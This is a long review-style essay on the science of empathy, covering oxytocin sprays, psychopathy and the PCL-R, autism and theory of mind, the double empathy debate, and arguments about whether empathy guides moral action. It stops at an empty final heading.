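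Oxytocin nasal spray doesn't make people in general noticeably more trusting, and there is no good evidence that it makes them kinder. It may lead distrustful men to risk a little more money on a stranger they will never meet, perhaps because they are less afraid of being cheated rather than more concerned for the stranger.

We can infer less from these results about the oxytocin that the brain makes itself. Brain cells release it at particular places and moments, such as when a mother nurses, and a spray that delivers a trace of the hormone 45 minutes before a game can't reproduce that. Oxytocin may still contribute to the bond between parents and children or between partners, as it seems to in voles, but experiments with strangers and small sums of money are a poor way to test this.

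## Can a person understand others without caring about them?

Psychopathy is usually cited as proof that a person can understand others without caring about them. It is a personality disorder that combines charm, lying and manipulation with a lack of remorse and, often, crime. Chang, Tillem and colleagues report in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (2021) that about 1% of adults and 15–25% of prisoners meet the usual criteria. In 1941 the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described patients who hid behind a "mask of sanity", copying normal emotions well enough to win people's trust.

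The neuroscientist James Blair later proposed that most children find other people's fear and distress unpleasant, so they learn not to cause them. A child whose amygdala responds weakly to these signals wouldn't learn this, but could still work out what others think. In 1996 Blair's group asked 25 people with psychopathy and 25 other inmates to interpret stories, and found no difference in theory of mind between the two groups. Blair later added the vmPFC to his account because it represents how good or bad an outcome is. In 2006 Kent Kiehl attributed psychopathy to a larger set of connected regions, which also includes the anterior cingulate.

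People with vmPFC damage seem to understand others while caring less about them, since they work less for strangers but can still reason about an opponent. But according to *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024), such patients rarely develop the full set of psychopathic traits.

### Twenty items and a cut-off

Clinicians diagnose psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed through research on prisoners. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case file and scores each of 20 items as 0, 1 or 2. In the United States, a total of 30 or more out of 40 counts as psychopathy.

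| Group of items | Most points available | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 8 | Charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation |
| Affective | 8 | Lack of remorse, shallow emotions, lack of empathy |
| Lifestyle | 10 | Impulsiveness, irresponsibility |
| Antisocial | 10 | Poor self-control, many kinds of crime |
| Two other items | 4 | Promiscuity, many short marriages |

Someone who scored zero on every affective item of the checklist could still reach 32 and receive the diagnosis without being callous at all. That must be rare, because the traits tend to occur together. But the checklist gives more weight to behaviour than to feeling, and Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022) warn in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* that it may label some repeat offenders with long histories of drug abuse as psychopaths.

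Researchers who study students and other members of the public mostly use questionnaires instead. Some questionnaires copy the checklist's structure, while others, such as the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, leave out criminal acts and score boldness, meanness and disinhibition separately. Boldness includes staying calm under stress, which is often an advantage, so a student with a high score may have little in common with a prisoner who scores 30 on the checklist. Questionnaires also depend on honest answers from people whose traits include lying, although Chang and colleagues say that the scores agree well with clinical ratings.

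### Dots on the wall

In 2018 Lindsey Drayton, Arielle Baskin-Sommers and colleagues at Yale tested whether prisoners take someone else's perspective when nobody asks them to. The 106 volunteers looked at pictures of a cartoon figure in a room with dots on the walls. Sometimes the figure faced all the dots, and sometimes a few were behind it. On each trial, the prisoners had to confirm how many dots either they or the figure could see.

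Suppose you can see two dots and the figure can see one. If you are asked how many the figure sees, you will answer more slowly than if the two counts matched, because your own view interferes. Most people are also slower when asked how many they see themselves, even though the figure's view is then irrelevant. Many researchers take this second delay as a sign that people register what others see without meaning to.

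Prisoners with high checklist scores could take the figure's perspective when the question required it, and their own view slowed them as much as it slowed other prisoners. But when they answered from their own perspective, the figure's view interfered less than it did for other prisoners. Those who showed less of this interference tended to have more assault charges. According to Medical Xpress (2018), Baskin-Sommers interprets the results to mean that people with psychopathy consider others' thoughts only when doing so serves a goal.

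A simpler explanation is that the figure may just draw the eye in the direction it faces, as an arrow would. Cecilia Heyes would call this submentalizing. In 2014 Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow, and people slowed down just as much. Later experiments gave the figure goggles that it could or couldn't see through, with conflicting results about whether this matters. The psychologist Joseph Newman had long argued that people with psychopathy overlook anything irrelevant to their current goal, whether or not it is social. Drayton's high scorers may therefore have been good at ignoring a distraction.

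Testing the same prisoners with both arrows and figures would help explain the difference. If high scorers also ignored arrows, the difference would be one of attention. If arrows slowed them normally but figures didn't, it would be specific to people. Either way, the result agrees with Blair's finding that people with psychopathy can take another person's perspective when they have to.

### Is their theory of mind intact?

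*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 7,463 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on theory of mind tests (a correlation of −.126, with a 95% interval from −.168 to −.083). It left out results that consisted only of reaction times, so this figure is about deliberate rather than automatic understanding.

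The correlation of −.126 between psychopathic traits and mindreading test scores means that one explains about 1.6% of the variation in the other. If both follow a bell curve, a person with above-average psychopathic traits has about a 46% chance of an above-average test score, compared with 54% for a person with below-average traits. The correlation between schizophrenia and poor theory of mind is much stronger, at about .5. Mindreading test scores also correlate strongly with general cognitive ability, so a small difference in ability could account for some of the link with psychopathy.

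The link was about as strong for clinical ratings (−.123) as for questionnaires (−.129), and for reasoning about thoughts (−.146) as for reasoning about feelings (−.118). The result for thoughts fits poorly with the classic picture, which predicts no problem with that kind of reasoning. In prisons, secure hospitals and other institutions, where researchers find most people with the full disorder, the correlation was −.107 and its interval included zero (−.237 to .023). Inmates may still be impaired, because the interval also includes correlations stronger than the overall average. The typical study had only a 22% chance of detecting an effect of the average size, which helps to explain why Blair's 50 inmates showed no difference.

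The difficulty of the test may also matter. Chang and colleagues found that people with psychopathic traits usually do well with simple cartoons and stories, but have trouble with complicated material, such as a 15-minute film of a dinner party, or when they have to judge what one character feels about another's feelings. Swindling someone probably requires less insight than following all the misunderstandings in such a film.

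One recent study points the other way. Gillespie and Abu-Akel (2025), in *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, showed the dinner-party film to 92 young adults, mostly women, and those with higher meanness scores understood it better. But the average meanness score was 44 on a scale of 0 to 57, which would be extraordinarily high even among prisoners. Scoring the answers backwards would produce an average this high and also reverse the finding. The result needs to be replicated before it counts for much against the 42 earlier studies.

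### Told to empathize

The claim that people with psychopathy feel little for others has more support, at least from questionnaires and simple tests. *Dissecting empathy* (2013), a study of 110 adults by Lockwood's group, found that those with more psychopathic traits were less affected by other people's emotions but no worse at working out their mental states. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010), by Jones, Happé and colleagues, found a similar split in boys. Those with psychopathic tendencies reported less concern for victims of aggression than other boys did but understood others about as well.

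Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues asked whether people with psychopathy are unable to share feelings or just don't do so by default. Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013) describes the experiment. Dutch authorities took 18 offenders with psychopathy to a scanner in Groningen. The offenders and a comparison group watched short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers then showed them the films again and asked them to try to feel what one of the people was feeling. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' own hands in the same ways to find the brain regions that respond to first-hand experience.

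During the first viewing, those regions were less active in the offenders than in the comparison group. After the instruction to empathize, the difference almost disappeared. Meffert's group concluded that psychopathy reduces the tendency to empathize more than the capacity, which resembles Drayton's finding about perspectives. The group suggested that therapy could aim to make empathy more automatic. But everyone watched the films in the same order, and the instruction may simply have made the offenders pay closer attention. Activity in these regions also doesn't show that anyone felt anything.

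Two later studies found that instructions to imagine another person's pain do not close the gap. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013), Decety, Chen and colleagues scanned 121 male prisoners as they looked at pictures of injuries. When the 37 men who scored 30 or more for psychopathy imagined the injuries happening to themselves, the regions that usually respond to pain became active. When they imagined the injuries happening to someone else, the response was abnormal, and the amygdala and insula responded less in men with more of the interpersonal and affective psychopathic traits. In *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* (2024), 100 female students did a similar task while researchers recorded their brain waves. The more callous students showed a smaller brain response linked to sustained attention when they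 imagined another person's injury, but not when they imagined their own.

Meffert's group asked people to feel with someone, while the other two studies asked them to imagine the person's situation. But I would put more weight on the larger studies, because with only 18 offenders, a difference that "almost disappears" could still be moderate.

### Does the psychopathic brain look different?

Brain scans support the classic picture much less than individual studies suggest. Deming and colleagues reviewed 101 studies that related psychopathy in adults to the activity or structure of the vmPFC, the anterior cingulate or the dmPFC. Of 1,573 statistical tests, 85.4% were not significant. Other recent reviews have found that the amygdala, which is central to Blair's theory, is also less consistently linked to psychopathy than researchers had thought.

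A study can miss a real effect. If every effect were real but each study had a 20% chance of detecting it, 80% of the tests would be null, compared with about 95% at the usual significance threshold if no effect were real. The observed rate lies between these figures. It could come from a few small effects, or from no effects and a tendency to publish positive findings. Studies with more statistical power found slightly fewer nulls, as expected if some small effects were real.

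The significant results are a bigger problem for the theories because they are inconsistent. They were scattered widely across the medial frontal lobes. One meta-analysis found the dmPFC overactive in psychopathy, and another found it underactive.

Some of the confusion may come from adding different traits together. Psychonomic Society's *Watching your brain wince* describes a study by Ana Seara-Cardoso and colleagues in which two groups of psychopathic traits were related in opposite ways to the brain's response to others' pain. People with more affective and interpersonal traits responded less. A total score could hide both relationships. The kind of emotion may matter too. PsyPost's *Psychopathy linked to fear-specific reductions in brain activity when taking another's perspective* (2021) describes a study of 94 offenders in which psychopathy was associated with less brain activity when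 they took the perspective of someone afraid, but not with a general reduction across emotions. Blair's theory would predict this problem with fear. However, *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* found that female prisoners' psychopathy scores were related to how activity was coordinated between brain regions, but not to how strongly their brains responded to others' pain.

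For now, neither an underactive amygdala nor a faulty vmPFC is an established marker of psychopathy, and a brain scan can't show that a particular person doesn't care about others. The evidence that someone can understand others without caring about them has to come from behaviour and self-reports.

### Callous, self-centred or antisocial

The largest collection of that evidence is Campos and colleagues' meta-analysis of 477 records and 142,692 people. Earlier reviews had often mixed psychopathy with antisocial behaviour. Campos and colleagues separated the two, where possible, by comparing offenders and other antisocial people who had few psychopathic traits to ordinary controls.

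The two groups had nearly opposite profiles. Antisocial people scored 0.43 standard deviations lower than controls on cognitive empathy, Campos and colleagues' term for understanding others' mental states, but only 0.11 lower on affective empathy. People high in psychopathy scored 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy and 0.40 lower on affective empathy than people low in it. The average person in a high-psychopathy group therefore had less affective empathy than about 66% of the comparison group, and less cognitive empathy than about 59%. The difference is one of degree, and many people with high psychopathy scores say they feel as much for others as other people do.

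Chang and colleagues read the evidence on antisocial people differently, concluding that those without psychopathy can understand others when a task calls for it, apart from subtle trouble judging emotions. Campos and colleagues found a larger gap on performance tests than on questionnaires, so the disagreement isn't just about what antisocial people believe about themselves.

Correlations with separate traits show where the lack of feeling is concentrated.

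| Trait | Correlation with cognitive empathy | Correlation with affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Callousness | −.26 to −.27 | −.34 to −.46 |
| Manipulative and grandiose traits | −.16 | −.25 |
| Impulsive and antisocial traits | −.03 to −.21 | −.03 to −.21 |
| Boldness | .03 | Not part of this comparison |

Callous people come closest to the classic picture, but they also report or show somewhat less understanding. Egocentricity, the habit of putting oneself first and using others, is most like the second row and is less strongly linked to both kinds of empathy. An egocentric person may notice another's distress and feel some of it, but give it little weight against what he wants. An impulsive offender may care about people and hurt them anyway because he misreads them or acts before he thinks. All three kinds of people can score high on psychopathy.

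These figures have two weaknesses. First, "affective empathy" covers sharing feelings, concern and personal distress, so a low score doesn't show which of them is reduced. Someone who feels less distress but the same concern might be a better helper, as the examples of kidney donors and aid workers suggest. Second, many of the scores come from questionnaires. Callousness and empathy scales both include questions about whether people care about others' feelings, so their scores would correlate even if neither predicted behavior.

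A better test of caring is whether someone will give something up for another person. In 2017 Lockwood's group gave healthy volunteers a choice like Joel's, between resting and squeezing a handle to earn money for someone else, and the least willing had higher levels of psychopathic traits. If diagnosed prisoners did the same task along with a demanding theory of mind test, researchers could see whether those who understand others well are also unwilling to make an effort for them.

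## Do autistic people lack empathy?

Autism is a lifelong developmental condition. Autistic people often find social communication hard, at least with people who aren't autistic, and tend to have intense interests and a strong preference for routine. Popular accounts often say they lack empathy, which groups them with people with psychopathy. This reputation grew out of a claim about theory of mind.

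### The 1985 experiment

In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) gave the Sally–Anne task to 61 children. The autistic children averaged nearly 12 years old, with the language skills of typical five-year-olds. The children with Down's syndrome averaged about 11, with the language skills of typical three-year-olds.

| Group | Passed |
|---|---|
| Typically developing children, aged about four | 23 of 27 (85%) |
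| Children with Down's syndrome | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Autistic children | 4 of 20 (20%) |

Every child could say where the marble really was and where Sally had left it, so memory can't explain the failures. A general learning difficulty can't explain them either, because the children with Down's syndrome had weaker language skills and still passed. In 1992 Alan Leslie and Laila Thaiss found that autistic children who failed questions about outdated beliefs did well on similar questions about outdated photographs.

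Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children lack a theory of mind, but four of the 20 they tested passed the false-belief task. In 1995, Francesca Happé found that typical children had an even chance of passing once their language reached a four-year-old's level, while autistic children needed the language of a nine-year-old. This looks more like a long delay than an absence. Autism also has many genetic causes, and The Transmitter's article *1985 paper on the theory of mind* raises the question of why they should all affect theory of mind.

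The test also can't show whether a child cares about Sally. A child who wrongly expects her to look in the box may still be sorry that she has lost her marble.

### Mind-blindness and systemizing

Simon Baron-Cohen later argued that all autistic people share a severe difficulty in understanding mental states, which he called "mind-blindness". Many autistic adults pass the Sally–Anne task, so his group designed harder tests, including the Eyes test.

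The mind-blindness theory didn't explain why many autistic people are so interested in how things work. In *Studies of Theory of Mind* (2001), Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues tested children with Asperger syndrome, a former diagnosis for autistic people without delayed language or intellectual disability. For their level of ability, the children did well on questions about physical causes and badly on questions about people.

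Baron-Cohen then proposed the empathizing–systemizing theory. Systemizing is the drive to work out the rules of a system, such as a machine or a timetable. Empathizing is the drive to identify what others think and feel and to respond with a fitting emotion. On this theory, autistic people are below average in empathizing and average or above in systemizing.

This definition of empathizing combines understanding with caring, and so does the questionnaire that measures it, the Empathy Quotient. In a 2004 study, 81% of 90 autistic adults scored 30 or less out of 80, compared with 12% of other adults. But some items ask whether people know what to do in social situations or can tell when someone wants to join a conversation, so someone who cared a great deal but often misread people would get a low score. *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) cites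 an analysis suggesting that such questionnaires test for autism rather than empathy.

### Reading people and caring about them

Researchers get a different result when they measure the components of empathy separately. In 2007 Kimberley Rogers and colleagues gave the Interpersonal Reactivity Index to 21 adults with Asperger syndrome and 21 other adults. The autistic adults reported less perspective-taking, about as much empathic concern and more personal distress. In 2008 Isabel Dziobek and colleagues showed autistic and non-autistic adults photographs of people in emotional situations. The autistic adults were worse at naming the emotions but reported as much concern for the people.

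The 2010 study of boys with psychopathic tendencies also included autistic boys, who had trouble working out what others thought but reported as much concern for victims of aggression as other boys did. On average, then, autistic people have more trouble understanding others than caring about them, while people with psychopathy have feeling for others reduced more than understanding. Many people in both groups don't fit these averages.

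High personal distress may help explain why autistic people can seem uncaring. Someone overwhelmed by a friend's crying may leave the room, and the friend may take this for indifference.

These studies were small, and some evidence suggests that autistic people also respond differently to others' feelings. *Overlapping and specific neural correlates for empathizing, affective mentalizing, and cognitive mentalizing* (Arioli, Cattaneo et al., 2021) pooled imaging studies and found that amygdala activity during empathy tasks differed between autistic and non-autistic people. One proposed reason is that autistic people look less at others' eyes, which would change what the amygdala responds to without changing how much they care.

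### Trouble identifying one's own feelings

Part of the reported difference in empathy seems to come from alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. A person with alexithymia may notice a tight stomach and not know whether it is fear, anger or hunger. In 2019 Emma Kinnaird and colleagues pooled 15 studies and found alexithymia in about 50% of autistic people and 5% of non-autistic people.

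Alexithymia is more common among autistic people (50%) than among others (5%), so researchers can mistake its effects for those of autism. Suppose alexithymia lowers scores on an empathy test by 10 points and autism by itself has no effect. The autistic group would lose 5 points on average (50% of 10) and the other group 0.5 (5% of 10), leaving a 4.5-point gap that researchers might attribute to autism.

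In 2010 Geoffrey Bird, Tania Singer and colleagues tested this by giving shocks to volunteers and to someone close to them, much as Singer had done with couples. The more alexithymia people had, the less their left anterior insula responded to the other person's pain, whether or not they were autistic. Once the researchers controlled for alexithymia, this response didn't differ between the autistic and non-autistic groups.

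Alexithymia doesn't explain all the difficulties autistic people have in understanding others. In 2016 Bethany Oakley and colleagues compared autistic people with non-autistic people who had similar levels of alexithymia. The two groups did equally well on the Eyes test, but the autistic group did worse at following the thoughts and feelings of characters in a film about a dinner party. Alexithymia therefore seems to affect how well people recognise emotions, while autism makes it harder to work out what others are thinking.

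These studies can't show that alexithymia causes the difference in empathy. If alexithymia is part of autism for some people, controlling for it also removes part of what the researchers wanted to measure. The usual questionnaire also asks people how well they know their own feelings, which people with alexithymia may judge poorly.

### Broken mirrors

In the 2000s some researchers blamed autistic people's social difficulties on faulty mirror neurons. If people understand an action by simulating it, someone whose mirror system responds weakly should have trouble grasping others' goals and feelings. In 2006 Mirella Dapretto and colleagues scanned children who were watching and imitating emotional faces, and found support for this "broken mirror" account. The autistic children had less activity than non-autistic children in part of the left inferior frontal gyrus, a presumed mirror area.

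That result has other explanations. The autistic children also had more activity in some visual areas, and *Atypical resource allocation may contribute to many aspects of autism* suggests that their brains may devote more resources to early stages of processing and fewer to later ones. According to *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research*, other studies have not consistently found reduced mirror activity, and there is little evidence that children benefit from the imitation training based on the idea.

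Autistic people do worse on many imitation tasks, but those tasks also require attention, memory and an understanding of the instructions. In the 2010 experiment described in *Intact imitation of emotional facial actions in autism spectrum conditions*, autistic adults imitated emotional facial movements normally.

Yates and Hobson (2020), in *Continuing to look in the mirror*, concluded that too little evidence supported the broken mirror account. They found more support for two newer models. In one, people copy goals and movements through separate routes, and only the movement route works differently in autism. In the other, the mirror system works normally, but the systems that control when people imitate others regulate it differently in autism. Even a damaged mirror system might not explain much, since mirror areas seem to help people identify movements rather than the reasons for them.

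### Brain activity during theory of mind tasks

Brain scans also give little support to the idea that autistic people lack a theory of mind. In 2013 Saxe's team scanned autistic and non-autistic adults as they read her stories about false beliefs and outdated photographs, and found similar brain activity in both groups.

*Specific Brain Activity During Theory of Mind Tasks in Autistic Individuals* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 18 imaging studies with 328 autistic and 314 non-autistic people. Both groups used the TPJ, the precuneus and the medial frontal cortex. The autistic group's network was less likely to include parts of the temporal lobe and cerebellum, or the right thalamus and right caudate, which are deep structures that help pass information around the brain. Li and colleagues suggest that autistic people process social information differently, rather than lacking the core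 ability.

That conclusion is plausible but hard to draw from these data. The researchers took the locations of activity in each study and looked up which regions those locations connect to in scans of 1,000 healthy young adults. So they inferred autistic people's networks from connections in other people's brains. Some of the tasks used false-belief stories, but others, such as following someone's gaze or watching faces in pain, need not involve theory of mind.

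Li and colleagues report that autistic people made more errors in only six of the 16 studies that reported performance. One of the six seems to be a study in which autistic people rated other people's embarrassment higher than the comparison group did, which isn't clearly an error.

### Misunderstanding in both directions

Most of this research examines how well autistic people understand others. In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that the misunderstanding is mutual, and called this the "double empathy problem". In his account, autistic and non-autistic people experience the world and express themselves differently, so each group finds the other hard to read. If he is right, non-autistic people should misread autistic people, and autistic people should understand one another better than they understand non-autistic people.

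There is good evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people. Tsang's *Where did the Double Empathy Theory Come From?* describes two experiments from 2016. Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues filmed people reacting to various situations and asked non-autistic viewers to guess what each person was reacting to. Viewers did worse when the person was autistic. Rosanna Edey and colleagues had people move two triangles around to act out mental states such as mocking or coaxing. Non-autistic viewers found the autistic people's animations harder to interpret.

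In 2017 Noah Sasson and colleagues found that non-autistic observers also formed, within seconds, worse impressions of autistic people than of others, and were less willing to talk to them or spend time with them. The bias disappeared when they read only what the autistic people had said, so the observers were reacting to voice, face and movement.

### Passing a story along

The second prediction, that autistic people understand one another better, has held up less well. In 2020, Crompton, Ropar and colleagues tested it in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, using a version of the game "telephone". A researcher told the first person in each chain a story containing 30 details, and each person retold it to the next. The autistic chains should lose the most details if the difficulty lies in autistic people, while the chains mixing autistic and non-autistic people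 should lose the most if it lies in the mismatch between them.

The mixed chains did worst, and their members also tended to report less rapport with one another. The same group repeated the experiment on a larger scale in a registered report, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025), and added a factual passage.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
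|---|---|---|
| Participants | 72 adults in Edinburgh | 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas |
| Length of each chain | 8 people | 6 people |
| Average details passed on | Non-autistic 12.4, autistic 13.0, mixed 8.9 | No reliable difference between types of chain |
| Rapport | Lowest in mixed chains | Highest in non-autistic chains |

The 2025 data favoured no difference between the types of chain, by about 8 to 1 for the story and 125 to 1 for the factual passage. The autistic chains lost details of the story slightly faster than the non-autistic chains, which the researchers hadn't predicted. People in autistic chains reported no more rapport than people in mixed chains. Telling people about one another's diagnoses seemed to raise rapport a little.

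Crompton and colleagues suggest that the later sample was more varied, so differences in age, gender or background may have hidden the effect. The earlier result was also fragile because it came from only three chains of each type, and one forgetful person leaves everyone later in the chain with less to pass on. In the researchers' own analysis, the mixed chains were already about 5.5 details behind the non-autistic ones after the first person, who was never autistic. The mixed chains then lost details more slowly than the other chains, although the paper says they lost them faster. Crompton and colleagues suggest that the first tellers may have simplified the story for an autistic listener, but they may also have just remembered less.

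Neither study fits the idea that autistic people communicate badly in general. But retelling a story depends mostly on memory and speech, so it is a weak test of whether people can infer what others are thinking. The volunteers in the 2025 study also had above-average IQs and spoke fluently, so its result may not extend to autistic people who have intellectual disabilities or don't speak.

*Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism* (2026) reports a more direct test. Researchers in Belgium secretly filmed five pairs, each with one autistic and one non-autistic person, and then asked them what they had been thinking at particular moments. Another 55 autistic and 51 non-autistic adults watched the films and guessed the thoughts. The autistic viewers were less accurate overall than the non-autistic viewers, and no better at guessing autistic people's thoughts. Viewers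 also found the autistic people harder to read.

This supports half of Milton's theory and counts against the other. However, the autistic people in the films were all talking to someone who wasn't autistic, and may have been hiding their usual manner. Autistic people often say they feel more at ease with one another, but people can feel at ease without reading each other's thoughts accurately.

### The argument over the theory

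Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024) argue in *The double empathy problem* that supporters of the idea have never defined "double empathy" clearly enough to test it. Researchers have cited studies of rapport, first impressions, emotion recognition and story retelling as evidence, but none of these is the same as empathy. For example, a person can retell a story perfectly without feeling anything for the listener. They advise against basing therapy or teaching on the idea until there is better evidence. In *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*, published in The Conversation, they add that the research has concentrated on autism and neglected other differences between people, such as gender.

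Bollen and van Grunsven reply that the older view has the same faults. A review of autism research found 31 different conceptions of empathy, and many tests treat non-autistic behaviour, such as eye contact, as the sign of empathy. They also point out that describing autistic people as unempathetic has helped to justify harmful treatments. They want researchers to give more weight to what autistic people say about their own lives.

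The criticism of the older research is fair, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence for the double empathy theory. Bollen and van Grunsven also say that misunderstandings between autistic people don't necessarily count against the theory, because autistic people grow up learning non-autistic habits and have little practice with one another. That may be true, but it makes the theory's second prediction very hard to refute. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether autistic people who have spent years together understand each other better than autistic strangers do.

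## Is empathy a good guide to moral action, and can it be trained?

Popular accounts describe autistic people as unempathetic. Such a description is a moral criticism only if empathy makes people behave better, which the psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz doubt. Prinz published an article called *Against Empathy* in 2011, and Bloom published a book with the same title in 2016.

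Bloom uses "empathy" to mean affect sharing. He compares it to a spotlight because it directs attention to one person and away from everyone else. In one of his examples, a faulty batch of vaccine makes a little girl gravely ill. People who share her parents' anguish may want to stop the vaccination programme, even if a dozen other children would then die. They can't share those children's suffering, because nobody knows which children would die.

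Prinz argues that people don't need empathy to tell right from wrong. They can see that evading taxes is wrong without feeling any particular victim's pain, and he thinks anger at injustice is a stronger motive than empathy. Bloom would prefer that people rely on compassion, which doesn't require sharing someone's pain, and on reasoning about what helps most.

Some of the best evidence for Bloom's worry comes from a 1995 study by Daniel Batson, who had spent years showing that concern leads people to help. His group played volunteers an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness, and let them move her up the waiting list for a treatment, ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. About three-quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with a third of those asked to stay objective.

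Bloom and Prinz also argue that people feel most for those who are close to them or like them, that one named victim moves people more than a statistic does, and that people's feelings barely change with the number of victims. The claim about closeness and similarity has held up much better than the claim about named victims.

### Fans in pain

In 2010 Grit Hein, Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 16 male football fans while a fan of their own team or of a rival team received painful shocks. The men could later reduce the other fan's pain by taking some of it themselves. According to the review *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy*, the left anterior insula responded more to a fellow fan's pain than to a rival's. Men with a stronger response were more willing to share the fellow fan's pain. When the rival suffered, activity rose in the right ventral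 striatum, which also responds to rewards. Men with more of this activity helped him less.

Sixteen people are too few to measure such correlations well, and the insula responds to anything that grabs attention. But the men had to endure pain to help, which makes this better evidence about motivation than a questionnaire.

Studies of race and pain have found a similar bias. *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* describes an experiment in which Chinese and white volunteers watched a needle prick someone's face or a cotton swab touch it. The anterior insula and anterior cingulate responded more to pain in faces of the viewer's own group. When the face belonged to the other group, the cingulate responded no more to the needle than to the swab.

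Researchers disagree about whether any group membership would have this effect. In *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain* (2013), volunteers placed in arbitrary mixed-race teams saw their teammates as more like themselves, but their brain responses to pain still depended on race, not team. In *Empathic Neural Responses Predict Group Allegiance* (2018), however, a one-word label was enough to produce a bias, as people responded more when a needle stabbed a hand labelled with their own religion than one labelled with another. Those who described themselves as more empathetic showed a larger bias, as Bloom would expect.

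The bias can change with experience. In a 2016 study by Hein's group, volunteers expected painful shocks, and another person sometimes gave up money to spare them. Help from an out-group member produced a prediction error in the anterior insula. Volunteers with a larger error signal later responded more strongly to the pain of a different member of that out-group.

### Pleasure at a rival's misfortune

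People sometimes enjoy a rival's suffering, which is worse than failing to share it. In 2011 Mina Cikara, Matthew Botvinick and Susan Fiske scanned the brains of 18 fans of two rival baseball teams, the Boston Red Sox and the New York Yankees. The ventral striatum became more active when the rival team failed, even when it was playing a third team. Fans with a stronger response said they would be more likely to do things like insult or hit a rival fan, but the researchers did not observe their actual behavior.

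Cikara, Emile Bruneau and Rebecca Saxe then asked which kind of empathy matters most in conflicts between groups. They studied parochial empathy, the gap between the empathy people feel for their own group and the empathy they feel for outsiders. Suppose Anna rates her empathy at 5 out of 10 for both groups, while Ben rates his at 9 for his own group and 1 for the other. Their totals are the same, but Anna's gap is 0 and Ben's is 8.

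In 2017, researchers reported results on Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' to refugees and Greeks' to Germans. People who felt more empathy for outsiders were more willing to help them and less willing to let them come to harm. People who felt more empathy for their own group showed the opposite pattern. Both results held after controlling for how much concern people generally feel for others. These are correlations, and hostility could cause the gap between empathy for one's own group and empathy for outsiders as easily as the gap causes hostility. But if the gap does cause hostility, a campaign that raised everyone's empathy could make a conflict worse, because people might direct the extra empathy to their own side.

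The same team had already found, in *Minding the Gap* (2015), that short descriptions of what individuals were thinking reduced parochial empathy. They did so by drawing attention away from group membership and towards the person's mind, and they didn't raise empathy overall. Theory of mind may therefore help correct this bias in empathy.

### One victim or many

The claim that a single named victim moves people more than a statistic has a much weaker record. The classic demonstration is *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), in which people who had just earned $5 for filling in a survey could give some of it to charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. *The identified victim effect* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) found the effect only when the identified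 victim was alone. Identifying the members of a group made almost no difference.

Neither result has replicated well. Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 work in 2024 and found that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving (95% interval from 0 to 0.3%), according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans, who were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

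A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects found an average correlation of .05, which explains 0.25% of the variation in giving. One of the studies, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of .004. When Maier's group corrected the meta-analysis for publication bias, the average fell to .002.

The effect may still exist under some conditions. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people gave more to identified victims when they were in a bad mood, but not when they were in a good mood. Like many of the oxytocin findings, this effect depends on a subgroup or a setting, and other laboratories need to test it.

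*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) helps explain why the identifiable victim effect seemed plausible. Adding a child's picture or story made people feel more, but it didn't make them willing to donate more, and in one experiment it made them willing to donate less. If feelings about a victim influence giving so little, they can't misdirect it much, which weakens both Bloom's complaint and the case for empathy as a motive.

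### Counting the victims

People do seem to neglect numbers. In a survey from the early 1990s, Americans said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. But this may have little to do with empathy, since most people find it hard to picture 200,000 of anything.

To reduce the problem, Christopher Hsee and colleagues proposed asking donors how much they would give to help one child before asking about the whole group. In the 2024 experiments on victims' pictures, this raised the amount people offered, whether or not they saw a picture. The donors apparently needed help scaling their gifts to the size of the group more than they needed to feel less.

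Dilemmas that trade one life against several provide a more direct test of the claim that feeling for one person can outweigh the interests of many. Takamatsu (2018), in *Turning off the empathy switch*, asked 275 people whether they would harm one person to save a larger number, and how they felt about the person they would harm. Those who felt less concern for the victim were more willing to do it, which fits the claim. However, people with psychopathic traits may also accept such sacrifices, so willingness to make them isn't a sign of good moral judgment. Takamatsu also measured concern, the feeling Bloom recommends, as well as distress.

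### Choosing not to feel

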